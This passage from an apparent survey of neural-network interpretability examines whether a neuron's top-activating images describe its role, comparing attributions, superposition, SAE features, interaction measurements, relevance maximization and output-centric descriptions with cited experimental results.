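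Another neuron in the same layer, number 9, illustrates the benefit of the atlas. The synthesised image that lowers its sum most shows smooth, low-frequency patterns, which suggests that the negative weights serve to detect smoothness. In the atlas, however, inhibition matters where it occurs together with excitation and keeps the neuron's response moderate. The atlas contains much more information than a list of top images, but the evidence for its usefulness consists of examples. Hamblin and colleagues did not test whether seeing an atlas helps people predict a neuron's behaviour.

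### Attributions that add up on every image

The method assumes that attributions add up to the target's activation. Hamblin and colleagues tested this for 20 class scores in several networks, using all the ImageNet validation images. The correlation between a score and the sum of its attributions was close to 1 for attributions in most hidden layers. It was much lower for pixels and the earliest layers, and in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations.

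This high correlation does not mean that the rest of the network is linear. On any one image, each ReLU is either on or off. While that pattern stays the same, the network computes a weighted sum plus a constant, and the gradient supplies the weights. A different image can switch different ReLUs on, and then the weights change. In the XOR circuit:

| h₁ | h₂ | Gradient | Attributions | Their sum | y |
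|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 and −1 | 1 and −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 and 1 | −0.5 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The attributions add up exactly in both rows, yet h₁ counts as excitation in one and as inhibition in the other. Someone who saw only the first image would expect a higher h₁ always to raise the output. An attribution describes one image, and attributions can add up exactly on every image even when the interaction is −2.

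The sum of the attributions can also leave out the bias. In the AND circuit with both neurons on, each attribution is 1, so they add up to 2, but the output is 1 because the bias is −1. Such gaps have little effect on the correlation between the sum and the output if they stay about the same across images.

Attributions multiply each gradient by an activation, so they leave out absent features. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(1 − q) is most active when the feature q is missing, but q then has an attribution of zero even though its absence is the reason for the neuron's activity. The neuron's top images may also have nothing visible in common. *What is Missing?* (2026) studies neurons like this and notes that most attribution methods highlight only what is present. It also finds that the weighted descriptions of Oikarinen and Weng can miss the difference between a feature that inhibits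 the neuron and one that has no effect on it, because the descriptions rely on activations after the ReLU.

### How superposition imitates inhibition

A tense image, which both excites and inhibits a neuron, need not contain anything relevant to that neuron. Under superposition, features share neurons, and later layers may need negative weights just to undo the overlap. Suppose four neurons represent six features, and each feature activates a different pair of neurons. A later neuron detects cars by computing ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − n₃ − n₄).

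| Feature present | Active neurons | E⁺ | E⁻ | Car detector's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Dog | 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Snow | 1 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bird | 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bread | 2 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chair | 3 and 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The detector makes no errors when one feature is present at a time. A picture of a dog excites it only because dogs and cars share neuron 1, and the negative weight from neuron 3 cancels this excitation. A researcher who saw the dog both excite and inhibit the detector might wrongly infer that cars look somewhat like dogs and that the network has learned to tell them apart. The detector can fail when several features appear together. For example, if the picture contains a car and a chair, the detector's sum is zero and it misses the car.

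*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) gives the usual definition of such interference, that the directions of two features are not at right angles. For the car (1, 1, 0, 0) and the dog (1, 0, 1, 0), the products of matching entries add up to 1, but they would add up to 0 if the directions were at right angles. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) explains that models that pack features together in this way need a ReLU because it removes small amounts of interference, which a purely linear readout would pass on.

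Hamblin and colleagues showed the same effect in toy networks trained to output the absolute value of each of six numbers. Doing this exactly requires 12 hidden neurons, and they trained networks with 12, 10, 8 and 6. Each input excited only its own output in the 12-neuron network, but in the smaller networks inputs also excited and inhibited other outputs. The smaller networks' answers were still mostly right when only one input was active, because excitation exceeded inhibition only for the correct output, but errors grew with the number of active inputs.

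In a second set of networks, trained to compute XOR for six pairs of inputs, some of the inhibition was meaningful. XOR requires negative weights even when features share no neurons. One way to build it is

y = ReLU(h₁ + h₂) − 2 · ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)

The AND circuit acts as an inhibitor here. When both inputs are on, its inhibition of 2 cancels an excitation of 2, and the output is correctly zero. When Hamblin and colleagues reduced the number of hidden neurons, meaningless cancellation also appeared, and it produced the same pattern of attributions as the meaningful cancellation.

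Researchers know which features matter for each output of a toy network but not of InceptionV1, so Hamblin and colleagues tested indirectly whether inhibition was specific to each neuron. If it were, different neurons should have different tense images. They took 20 random neurons from each layer, collected the images with the largest attributions for each, and divided the number of distinct images by the total collected. A value of 1 means that no two neurons shared an image, and 0.05 means that all 20 had the same ones. Lists of maximally activating images scored close to 1 in every layer. Lists of images with large attributions scored much lower in deep layers, where many neurons shared images of dog faces, birds or emergency vehicles.

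Superposition would produce this result, but it isn't the only possible cause. An image that strongly activates the whole earlier layer will have large attributions for almost any later neuron, whether or not features share neurons. Hamblin and colleagues answer that each shared image shows one striking thing rather than many features at once, but a single striking object may still activate a layer unusually strongly. Under either explanation, the result is a good reason to distrust tense images in deep layers.

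Superposition doesn't always require cancellation. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that a network can arrange features that tend to occur together so that their overlap strengthens the right signal. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) separated useful weights from those that only reflect overlap, in a toy model built to contain both. Removing some of the unhelpful weights lowered the model's error below its original level.

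### Describing groups and directions

If neurons act together, it seems natural to describe them together. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) argued in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* that the preferred images of single neurons are insufficient and sometimes misleading. They borrowed the idea of a tuning dimension from neuroscience: a property of the stimulus, such as the angle of an edge, that accounts for much of the variation in the activity of a group of neurons. Their method finds directions along which a layer's activations vary and synthesises a series of images along each one. A reader can see edges turn or stripes become finer across a series, whereas a top image would show only one angle and one spacing.

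The version based on independent component analysis, a standard statistical technique, found all three known dimensions of an artificial set of 28 edge filters. It also found all seven dimensions that the researchers expected in each of the first two layers of InceptionV1. But they judged success by looking for properties they already had in mind, and they warned that this risked confirmation bias. They did not test deeper layers, where nobody knew which dimensions to expect.

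More recent methods group neurons by what they respond to. *NeurFlow* (2025) groups neurons with similar concepts and measures interactions between the groups. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) traces concepts across neurons in several layers of image classifiers, because descriptions of single neurons don't show how widely a concept can spread. Grouping by similarity works less well where inhibition matters. The neurons that inhibit a curve detector respond to curves in other orientations, so they would probably be grouped separately from the neurons that excite it, even though the detector depends on both.

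In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out what a group of neurons can represent that a single neuron cannot. A ReLU neuron in a sparse autoencoder is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations, so it can pick out a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates all examples of the concept from everything else. If a group counts as active only when all its neurons are, their boundaries together can enclose a region from many sides. Each neuron may then be active for unrelated things that do not activate the group. The group still cannot isolate a concept if other things lie between the concept's examples.

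Zhang and colleagues scored groups by F1, which is high only if the group catches most examples of a concept and little else. For photographs of a tench, a kind of fish, F1 rose from 0.446 with one neuron to 0.768 with five. However, each added neuron also excludes some genuine examples. Across ten image classes and five kinds of review text, 13 of the 15 concepts scored best with several neurons when the SAE used ordinary ReLUs. When the comparison also included SAEs that keep only the most active neurons and silence the rest, 12 of the 15 scored best with a single neuron. In those SAEs, though, a neuron's activity depends on how active the others are, so even a good one-neuron label describes something that several neurons determine together.

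*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) pairs each neuron in the last layer of an image model with one of the attention heads that use its output. Some pairs have a clearer meaning than the neuron alone, but others still respond to several unrelated things.

Directions are the more popular alternative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes a general shift from neurons to features that correspond, in a layer's activations, to directions or to curved surfaces with a few dimensions. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the model's early layers to find curve detectors for orientations that no single neuron seemed to cover. The SAEs also split some neurons with several meanings into features with fewer meanings.

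A neuron can have several meanings even when its layer has enough dimensions to give each feature a separate, non-interfering direction. Suppose two neurons represent two features. The first feature raises both neurons' activations, while the second raises one and lowers the other. Each neuron then responds to both features, although the features are at right angles and do not interfere. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this among three ways in which a neuron can have several meanings without superposition. In such a case, choosing directions that align with the features solves the problem completely. A neuron may also be mislabeled as having several meanings. Zhang and colleagues cite an argument by Nick Cammarata (2026) that neurons which seem to have several meanings often detect one coherent pattern.

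SAEs can also miss many of a model's features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that an SAE with 13 million features for a language model had features for some neighbourhoods of San Francisco, while the model had information about small coffee shops in the city. This comparison suggests that the model had at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE.

Features would still interact even if we had a complete list of their directions. They may add up within a layer, but the next layer applies a nonlinear function to the sum. If h₁ and h₂ in the AND circuit are SAE features instead of neurons, the table and the interaction stay the same.

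### How strongly neurons and features interact

The two circuits show that interactions can be large, but trained networks may mostly avoid them. In image classifiers, the evidence is indirect. In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) studied three convolutional networks and estimated how much information each neuron's activation carries about the network's confidence in the correct class. They also measured how much more information a pair of neurons carries than the better of the two, and how much a third neuron adds to the best pair. The ratio of the third neuron's gain to the pair's gain rose from about 0.2–0.3 near the input to 0.4–0.55 near the output.

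Descriptions of single neurons therefore leave out information that only several neurons together provide, and they leave out more of it in deeper layers. This does not by itself imply an interaction as measured by I. If the output were h₁ + h₂ and the two varied independently, the pair would reveal much more than either neuron alone, but I would be zero.

*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) measured interactions between parts of the input. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, it selected ten blocks of low-level features and estimated the interaction for every possible combination of them. Only a few of the 1,023 combinations had a sizeable interaction. The calculation favours solutions with few interactions, which may account for part of this result, and the interactions were between parts of an image, not between neurons.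 Still, the result suggests that a network might need only a small number of interactions.

More direct tests come from language models, where researchers remove components one at a time and then together, and compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. In the AND circuit with both neurons on, removing either neuron lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both, so the joint effect is smaller than the sum. In an OR circuit, where either neuron is enough, removing one changes nothing but removing both lowers the output by 1, so the joint effect is larger than the sum. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses this difference to tell AND-like connections from OR-like ones.

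Backups are common enough to cause mistakes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removed eleven attention heads from the small version of GPT-2 while it completed sentences with the right name. The heads' separate effects added up to 0.67, but removing all of them together lowered the model's margin in favour of the right name by 1.30, about half of the original 2.57. For a random set of eleven heads, the separate effects added up to roughly the effect of removing them together. Some of the heads in the first set take over only when others fail, so tests of single heads underestimate their effect.

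A model trained on single-cell data showed the opposite pattern. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that removing two related SAE features together typically had 74% of the summed effects of removing each one separately, and that none of the 20 pairs exceeded the sum. The paper interprets this as redundancy. But the combined effect would also fall short of the sum if both features had to be active to have an effect, like the neurons in the AND circuit, so the ratio alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

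In language models, adding up the separate effects of single neurons may be a reasonable start. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured interactions for 184 pairs of the most important neurons in one model and 43 in another. On each prompt, the summed interactions correlated only weakly (0.20 and 0.18) with the amount by which single-neuron effects fell short. The paper concludes that interactions are noise around a mostly additive ranking. This supports the additive ranking as an average over many neurons, but it is weaker evidence about any one pair, because large interactions with opposite signs cancel in a sum.

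An additive model cannot represent an effect that depends on the product of two activations, however much data it has (*Mechanistic Tomography*, 2026). Checking every pair for such effects takes a lot of work, since a set of 64 components has 2,016 pairs and a layer of 512 neurons has 130,816. If only a few pairs matter, though, changing many components at once in planned combinations can find them with far fewer tests. Finding four effects planted among 2,080 possible ones should take about 25 measurements by a standard rule of thumb. *PolySAE* (2026) instead builds interactions into the SAE itself by adding terms for pairs and triples of features. The strength of its learned interactions is almost unrelated to how often the features occur together (a correlation of 0.06), so looking for features that often share top examples would be a poor way to find the ones that interact.

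*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) provides the most thorough measurement of how SAE features combine. For each prompt, the researchers took the 16 most active features at one point in a language model, removed 384 random subsets of them and recorded how the model's answer changed. They fitted an additive model, which only sums the features' separate effects, to 256 of the results and tested it on the other 128. Their main measure is the share of the variation that the additive model does not explain. If all four combinations of h₁ and h₂ are equally likely, this share is one third for the AND circuit and 100% for the XOR circuit.

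The trained models were much closer to additive. The share was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, but it was often small. For subject–verb agreement in the model Mistral-7B, it was about 2%. It rose to 12% when Ma and colleagues replaced the SAE features with random mixtures of the same features, and the SAE features had the lower share in all 18 such comparisons. SAE directions thus combine more simply than arbitrary ones, which is a point in their favour. Allowing for interactions between pairs also improved the predicted ranking of subsets in all 18 cases, though there was little room for improvement, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.978 to 0.996.

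These tests removed features that were already active, mostly in late layers, where little computation remains. The results were far less additive when Ma and colleagues steered a model by adding features from outside. They took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, tried 1,024 combinations and measured the overall effect on 1,400 exam questions. A model that adds up the directions' separate effects left 64% of the variation unexplained, and including interactions between pairs reduced this only to 39%.

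## What a neuron responds to and what it does to the output

A neuron's top images can mislead even if its effect simply adds to those of other neurons. Its incoming and outgoing weights are different numbers, so it can respond to one thing and promote another. Most labelling methods link the two by assuming that the larger a neuron's activation, the larger the part its labelled concept plays in the network's processing. *MICLIP* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the activation-magnitude assumption.

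A neuron's activation partly indicates its effect on the output in the simplest case, a neuron in the last hidden layer of a classifier that computes each class score as a weighted sum. A neuron with activation a and outgoing weight w adds w·a to the score, so for one neuron and one class, a larger activation means a larger contribution. But a neuron with a larger activation can contribute less than another neuron. An activation of 10 with a weight of 0.01 adds 0.1, while an activation of 1 with a weight of 0.5 adds 0.5. The activation also doesn't show whether the neuron raises or lowers the score. A neuron that responds to snow may have a weight of −0.5 to the class "beach", so more snow lowers the "beach" score.

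For neurons further from the output, w isn't constant, because it depends on which later ReLUs are on. Ranking images by a single neuron's activation can then also put them in the wrong order of effect. Someone who wants to change how a network handles snow relies more heavily on the assumption than someone looking for a neuron's top images, because they have to rank neurons for a concept rather than images for a neuron.

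### Choosing neurons for a class

Shi and colleagues tested several ways of ranking neurons for a concept. For each ImageNet class, they chose five neurons, doubled their activations or set them to zero, and measured the change in accuracy on that class. If the neurons are well chosen, doubling their activations should raise accuracy and zeroing them should lower it.

Their own method, MICLIP, doesn't use the size of a neuron's activation to choose it. It starts with 100,000 photographs and records one layer's activations for each. It also records two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that CLIP uses to compare pictures with words: one of the photograph and one of the class name that the network predicted, right or wrong. MICLIP then trains a linear map from the activations to CLIP's embedding space. If sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the mapped activations of photograph i and the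 embedding that belongs to photograph j, training reduces

−log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) )

This quantity is small when a photograph's activations are closer to that photograph's embedding than to the embeddings of other photographs. MICLIP applies it to the image embeddings to link neurons to inputs, and to the predicted class names to link neurons to outputs.

The map is linear, so its result is a sum of one vector per neuron, each scaled by the neuron's activation. To find neurons for "zebra", MICLIP ranks them by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the word's embedding, and keeps the top five. Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so scaling a neuron's activation up or down doesn't change its rank.

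Shi and colleagues compared MICLIP with four other methods. One takes the five neurons with the highest average activation on photographs of the class. Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect choose the neurons whose activations best match the concept. The fourth method, which is the closest to a list of top images, has a multimodal model describe the patches that activate each neuron most, then picks the neurons whose descriptions best fit the class name. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after doubling and after removal. Without intervention, accuracy was 80.1% for ResNet-50, 80.3% for the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and 61.1% for CLIP.

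| Units and method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, average activation | +2.27 / −8.98 | −0.19 / −1.43 | −8.05 / −23.30 |
| Neurons, Network Dissection | +0.78 / −2.95 | +0.35 / −0.37 | +0.23 / −0.88 |
| Neurons, CLIP-Dissect | +3.05 / −12.31 | +0.19 / −0.04 | −0.04 / −1.16 |
| Neurons, descriptions of top patches | +1.71 / −8.04 | −0.04 / −0.04 | −0.29 / −0.14 |
| Neurons, MICLIP | +5.32 / −17.24 | +0.18 / −0.04 | +1.10 / −1.50 |
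| SAE features, average activation | +4.34 / −11.98 | +3.68 / −22.77 | +0.43 / −15.94 |
| SAE features, Network Dissection | +0.02 / −0.08 | +1.12 / −4.03 | +0.50 / −1.99 |
| SAE features, CLIP-Dissect | +2.27 / −7.30 | +5.04 / −27.78 | +4.85 / −11.05 |
| SAE features, descriptions of top patches | +0.91 / −2.88 | +1.90 / −7.55 | +1.33 / −2.83 |
| SAE features, MICLIP | +3.89 / −10.99 | +5.57 / −32.04 | +5.88 / −17.70 |

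The activation-magnitude assumption fails most clearly in CLIP. Removing the five neurons with the highest average activation for a class lowered accuracy by 23.30 points. But doubling their activations also lowered accuracy, by 8.05 points, so they did not simply carry evidence for the class. A likely explanation is that some neurons have high activations for every class. Such neurons would rank in the top five even for classes as different as zebras and teapots, and raising or lowering their activations would disturb the whole network.

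This failure comes from ranking neurons by their average activation, not from using top images. Choosing neurons by descriptions of their top patches had almost no effect in CLIP. In ResNet-50, it worked about half as well as MICLIP when neurons were removed and about a third as well when they were doubled, and both changes were in the expected direction.

Several other results weaken the case for MICLIP. In ViT-B/16, the neurons selected by each method had little effect on accuracy. The largest change was 1.43 points, and removing the neurons selected by MICLIP changed accuracy by only 0.04 points. These "neurons" are dimensions of the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, and they may not correspond to anything meaningful. SAE features from the same layer had effects of up to 32 points. In ResNet-50, selecting SAE features by average activation also worked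 better than selecting them by MICLIP, both for doubling and for removal. All six removals based on average activation lowered accuracy, and four of the six doublings raised it, so average activation is a useful but imperfect guide to a unit's effect on the output.

MICLIP's evidence about a neuron's effect on the output is also only correlational, because during training it records which predictions accompany which activations without changing any neuron. A neuron that responds to snow will often be active when the network predicts "ski", even if all its outgoing weights are zero. The network is also right about 80% of the time, so the predicted class name usually describes the photograph too. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) analyses this problem for language models. The effect predicted by fitting the output to a feature's activation can differ from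 the effect of actually changing that activation, partly because other features vary along with the chosen one. Ordinary inputs also produce only some combinations of activations, so they don't show how the output depends on activations in other combinations.

Shi and colleagues trained two reduced versions of MICLIP, one linked only to images and one only to predictions. In ResNet-50, the neurons selected with the prediction version had larger effects (+5.71 and −17.98 points) than those selected with the image version (+3.71 and −12.63). The order reversed on a texture dataset that MICLIP had not seen in training, where removing the image version's neurons lowered CLIP's accuracy by 5.18 points, compared with 0.53 for the prediction version and 0.91 for the full method. Doubling the prediction version's neurons should have raised accuracy but lowered it by 2.60 points.

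The paper concludes that combining the two links is essential, but the full method fell between the two reduced versions in 12 of 16 comparisons, which looks more like a compromise. The image version is more informative about whether inputs reveal output effects, because it used no information about predictions and still found ResNet-50 neurons with about two thirds of the effect that the prediction version achieved.

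### CLIP neurons that act through later attention heads

A neuron can also be very active on an image but have little effect on the output because later layers use little information from the positions where it is active. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) studied a version of CLIP that splits an image into patches and computes every neuron's activation separately for each patch. Attention heads in later layers copy information from the patches to an additional position, the class token, which the network uses to produce its output.

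The direct effect of these neurons, the part that goes straight to the output without passing through later layers, is nearly the same for every image, so it reveals little. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore calculated the second-order effect, which passes from the neuron through all later attention heads and then to the output:

φ(x) = Σₕ Σᵢ pᵢ(x) · αₕᵢ(x) · vₕ

Here pᵢ is the neuron's activation at position i, and αₕᵢ is the attention weight from the class token to that position in head h. The vector vₕ depends only on the network's weights and gives the direction in which the head moves the output. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 at a patch with an attention weight of 0.01 in one image, and an activation of 1 at a patch with a weight of 0.5 in another. The products are 0.04 and 0.5, so the neuron has more than twelve times the effect in the second image, even though its activation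 there is a quarter as large.

Gandelsman and colleagues found that each neuron's second-order effect matters on only about 2% of images. On the rest, they could replace it with its average without losing much accuracy. The effect was also simple enough to approximate by a single direction in the space that CLIP uses for both images and text, so they could describe it in words. One neuron's effect pointed towards "snowy" and "frost", and another's towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet".

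This can be reconciled with Oikarinen and Weng's finding that the 2% of images that activate a neuron most account for only about 10% of its impact in ResNet-50. They ranked images by activation and added up even tiny changes, whereas Gandelsman and colleagues ranked images by effect and looked at accuracy. Extreme images may therefore still matter most if they are chosen by the size of the neuron's effect rather than by its activation.

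The descriptions could also be used to predict the output. To make CLIP mistake dogs for deer, the researchers took neurons that push the output from "dog" towards "deer", collected other words linked to those neurons, and generated pictures of dogs that included the things the words named. On average, 22.7 of 100 pictures fooled CLIP, compared with 6.3 when they chose the words by ablation effects and 0.3 when they used random neurons. For four other pairs of classes, only 5 to 8 pictures in 100 fooled CLIP, but this was still more than with any alternative.

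A neuron's second-order effect is only one of its routes to the output, however. When the researchers replaced the second-order effects of all neurons in one layer with their averages, accuracy fell to 29.6%. When they replaced the activations themselves, so that later layers could respond to the change, accuracy fell only to 52.3%. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which other parts of the network make up for the loss, and therefore prefer the second-order measure. This makes sense for measuring what a neuron contributes in normal operation. But clamping a neuron also triggers self-repair, so the smaller drop is closer to the effect clamping would have. The formula also leaves out a neuron's influence on where later heads attend and its effects on other neurons.

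### Describing features by what they promote

A feature's effect on the output is easier to describe in a language model, because the output is already a list of words with probabilities. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is most active on sentences about business and competition. Amplifying it made the model write about war. The two are connected because the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but someone who had read only the sentences that activate it most would not have predicted the effect.

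The researchers compared the usual descriptions, based mainly on the text that activates a feature most, with descriptions from two methods based on outputs. The first method multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final state into word scores, and lists the words with the highest and lowest scores. The second clamps the feature to a high value on 32 random passages and lists the words whose scores change most. A language model then turns each list into a short description.

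The researchers then gave every description an input test and an output test. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model under study continued short prompts such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. A judge model had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

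Descriptions based on activating text did better on the input test, and those based on outputs did better on the output test. On the output test for SAE features in the residual stream of the small model Gemma-2, the judge picked the right texts for 49.2% of the descriptions based on activating text and 56.5% of those based on word scores. Descriptions from top examples therefore did well above chance at capturing the output effect, but worse than those from word scores, which require only a single matrix multiplication and no examples. Combining the sources usually worked best on both tests.

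The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description, for another 23% the two complemented each other, and for 13% they had no clear relation. These features had descriptions that passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common among features in general.

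Another experiment gives some evidence that inputs and outputs match. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 "dead" features, which no text in a large dataset had activated, and built prompts from the words that each feature promotes or suppresses. In the residual stream, 62% of the features activated on at least one of their prompts, compared with only 9% in the other type of layer tested. The test was lenient, because each feature had about 1,600 prompts and any activation counted as success.

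Word lists can describe only effects that have names, so they suit a feature for war better than one for a position in the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also did not separate promotion from suppression. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) adds that a feature may make a coherent contribution without pushing word scores in one shared direction. For a vision network, the equivalent would be a list of class scores, which would poorly describe a neuron that detects stripes.

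### Images in which a neuron contributes most

A researcher can keep the familiar format of a few example images and change only how to choose them. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, introduced relevance maximization, which picks the images in which a neuron contributes most to a prediction. It starts with the score of one class and divides it among the neurons of the layer before, then among those of the layer before that. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and a weight wᵢⱼ to neuron j, it receives this share of neuron j's relevance Rⱼ:

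Rᵢ←ⱼ = (aᵢ · wᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖ · wₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

A neuron's relevance is the sum of its shares. If neuron j is inactive, it has no relevance to pass on.

Suppose the next layer computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂). In one photograph both neurons have an activation of 5, so the output is 0 and neither has any relevance. In another, x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 0, so the output is 2 and x₁ receives all the relevance. Ranking the photographs by x₁'s activation would put the first on top, but ranking them by its relevance would reverse the order. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) makes a similar correction for SAE features in language models by using attributions, like those of Hamblin and colleagues, instead of activations.

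In VGG-16, an older convolutional classifier, Achtibat and colleagues found a channel whose most strongly activating images showed brightly coloured cars, along with bananas and artichokes. The channel was most relevant for the classes alligator, limousine and crocodile. It apparently detects a coarse pattern that the network uses to recognise reptile scales. For the top alligator image, the channel accounted for 5.1% of the layer's total relevance and ranked second. For the image that activated it most, an ambulance, it accounted for 0.8% and ranked 27th.

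The paper slightly overstates its case in calling the contribution to the ambulance insignificant, because 0.8% is about four times the average share in a layer of 512 channels. The high relevance for the alligator image is also unsurprising, since the image was chosen for high relevance. Still, pictures of cars and fruit would not have led anyone to guess "alligator".

Sometimes the two lists show different uses of the same pattern. Another channel's top images by activation contained thin white lines, such as spider webs and whiskers, while its top images by relevance mostly contained white lettering. The network was using the channel to detect watermarks, which helped it recognise safes, whistles and can openers because many training photographs of those objects had one. Someone checking the network for such shortcuts could easily have missed this one by looking only at the top images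 by activation.

Neurons with similar top images can have opposite effects on the output. Achtibat and colleagues examined a group of channels that all responded to buttons and keys, often in the same parts of a picture. The channels for round buttons counted towards the class "remote control", and the channel for keyboard layouts counted against it. For "laptop", these effects were almost reversed. The label "buttons" would fit all these channels, but it does not show which class would gain from increasing a channel's activation.

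It is less clear how often the two lists differ. In one ResNet layer, average activation and average relevance correlated at only 0.11 across the positions of a channel. At one strongly active position, the correlation across images was 0.55. These figures come from a single example, and the channels with reptiles and watermarks are case studies. In an experiment reported in the paper, people shown relevance-based examples were better at detecting whether a classifier relied on a black border. But the other groups saw only heat maps, so the experiment doesn't show that choosing examples by relevance is better than choosing them by activation.

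Relevance also differs from the change in output that an intervention would cause. In the photograph where x₁ and x₂ are both 5, x₂ has no relevance, yet removing it would raise the output from 0 to 5. Relevance maximization therefore misses images in which inhibition cancels excitation.

### How often selectivity and output effect agree

A defender of top images could reply that these examples are exceptions. Training adjusts a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together, and a snow detector lowers the network's error only if later layers use it for something related to snow. What a neuron responds to should therefore usually match its effect on the output.

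In the final layer, what a neuron responds to matches what it does to the output, because its activation is itself part of the output. When Shi and colleagues tested labelling methods on this layer, using average activation alone gave the correct class name for 99.4% of the units, but this result is not evidence about hidden neurons.

For hidden layers, most of the evidence concerns class selectivity, and it dates from 2018 to 2023. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) measured it with an index:

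selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

The first term, μ_max, is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. The index is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. When researchers removed neurons one at a time, the index barely predicted how much overall accuracy would fall. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), which reviews this work, notes that most neurons had little impact and that the important ones were as likely to have unclear preferences as clear ones.

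But overall accuracy is a poor test of this question. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, if removing a neuron lowers accuracy on one class by 50 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 points, and small gains on other classes can hide even that. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) looked at each class separately and found that removing a single selective neuron could cause a large drop in accuracy for one class. Selectivity predicted this kind of importance reasonably well. This is the defender's best evidence, and it fits the example of the snow neuron and ski resorts.

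Still, *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) found that the class harmed by removing a neuron was not always the one for which the neuron was selective. The same paper notes that redundancy makes the effects of single removals hard to interpret, as with the attention heads in GPT-2. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that removing selective neurons did more damage early in training than later.

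Another experiment penalised class selectivity during training instead of removing neurons. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that the resulting networks largely worked as well as those trained without the penalty, and sometimes better, and suggests that studying class selectivity in single neurons may be a distraction. The experiment shows that a network can do without class-selective neurons, but not that these neurons affect the wrong classes in networks that have them. Class selectivity is also a narrow form of selectivity. A neuron in a middle layer that responds only to stripes may score low on the class selectivity index because many classes have stripes, even though its top images describe it well.

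*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) studied eight SAE features from the last stage of an aircraft classifier. For three of them, all of the top 50 image patches came from a single type of aircraft, such as the Boeing 747. Suppressing any of the eight features across the whole image lowered the score of the correct class, as the top patches would suggest, but the size of the drop varied. It was smallest for the feature with the least class-specific patches and largest for the Boeing 747 feature.

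But the effects were tiny. The correct class's score fell by 0.098 on average, and no predictions changed, even though Sharma tested each feature on the images that activated it most. Blurring the area around the top patch lowered the score by 4.5 and changed 22% of predictions, while blurring a random area of the same size changed 4.5%. The classifier therefore relied on evidence in the areas marked by the top patches, but it did not need any single feature that represented that evidence. The eight features were hand-picked from a late layer, after which only averaging and the final classification step remain. In middle layers, more computation follows, so even the direction of the effect is harder to predict from the images.

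## How context changes a neuron's effect

A hidden neuron's effect on the output can depend on its context, meaning the rest of the input and the state of the other neurons. "Context dependence" covers three situations, which have different consequences for describing neurons by their top images.

Context can change how strongly a neuron responds. For example, *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* describes a neuron that responds to grass only near animals. This dependence on context is part of the neuron's selectivity, so a complete response profile would include it. The top images can suggest it if the animals around the grass are visible, but confirming it would require pictures of grass alone, which are not among the top images.

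Context can also change what a given activation causes. Let f(h, c) be the network's output when the neuron has activation h and everything else is in state c. Forcing the neuron from 0 to a value k changes the output by

f(k, c) − f(0, c)

This difference can vary from image to image even though k stays the same. Even a complete record of the neuron's activations can't reveal it. The best-known example is the image-generating network whose "door" neurons don't add doors to the sky.

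A neuron that is essential for one task can be irrelevant to another. For example, a user can ask a vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, to describe a photograph or to transcribe a sign in the same photograph. The instruction changes both c and which output counts as correct.

### Finding neurons that produce doors

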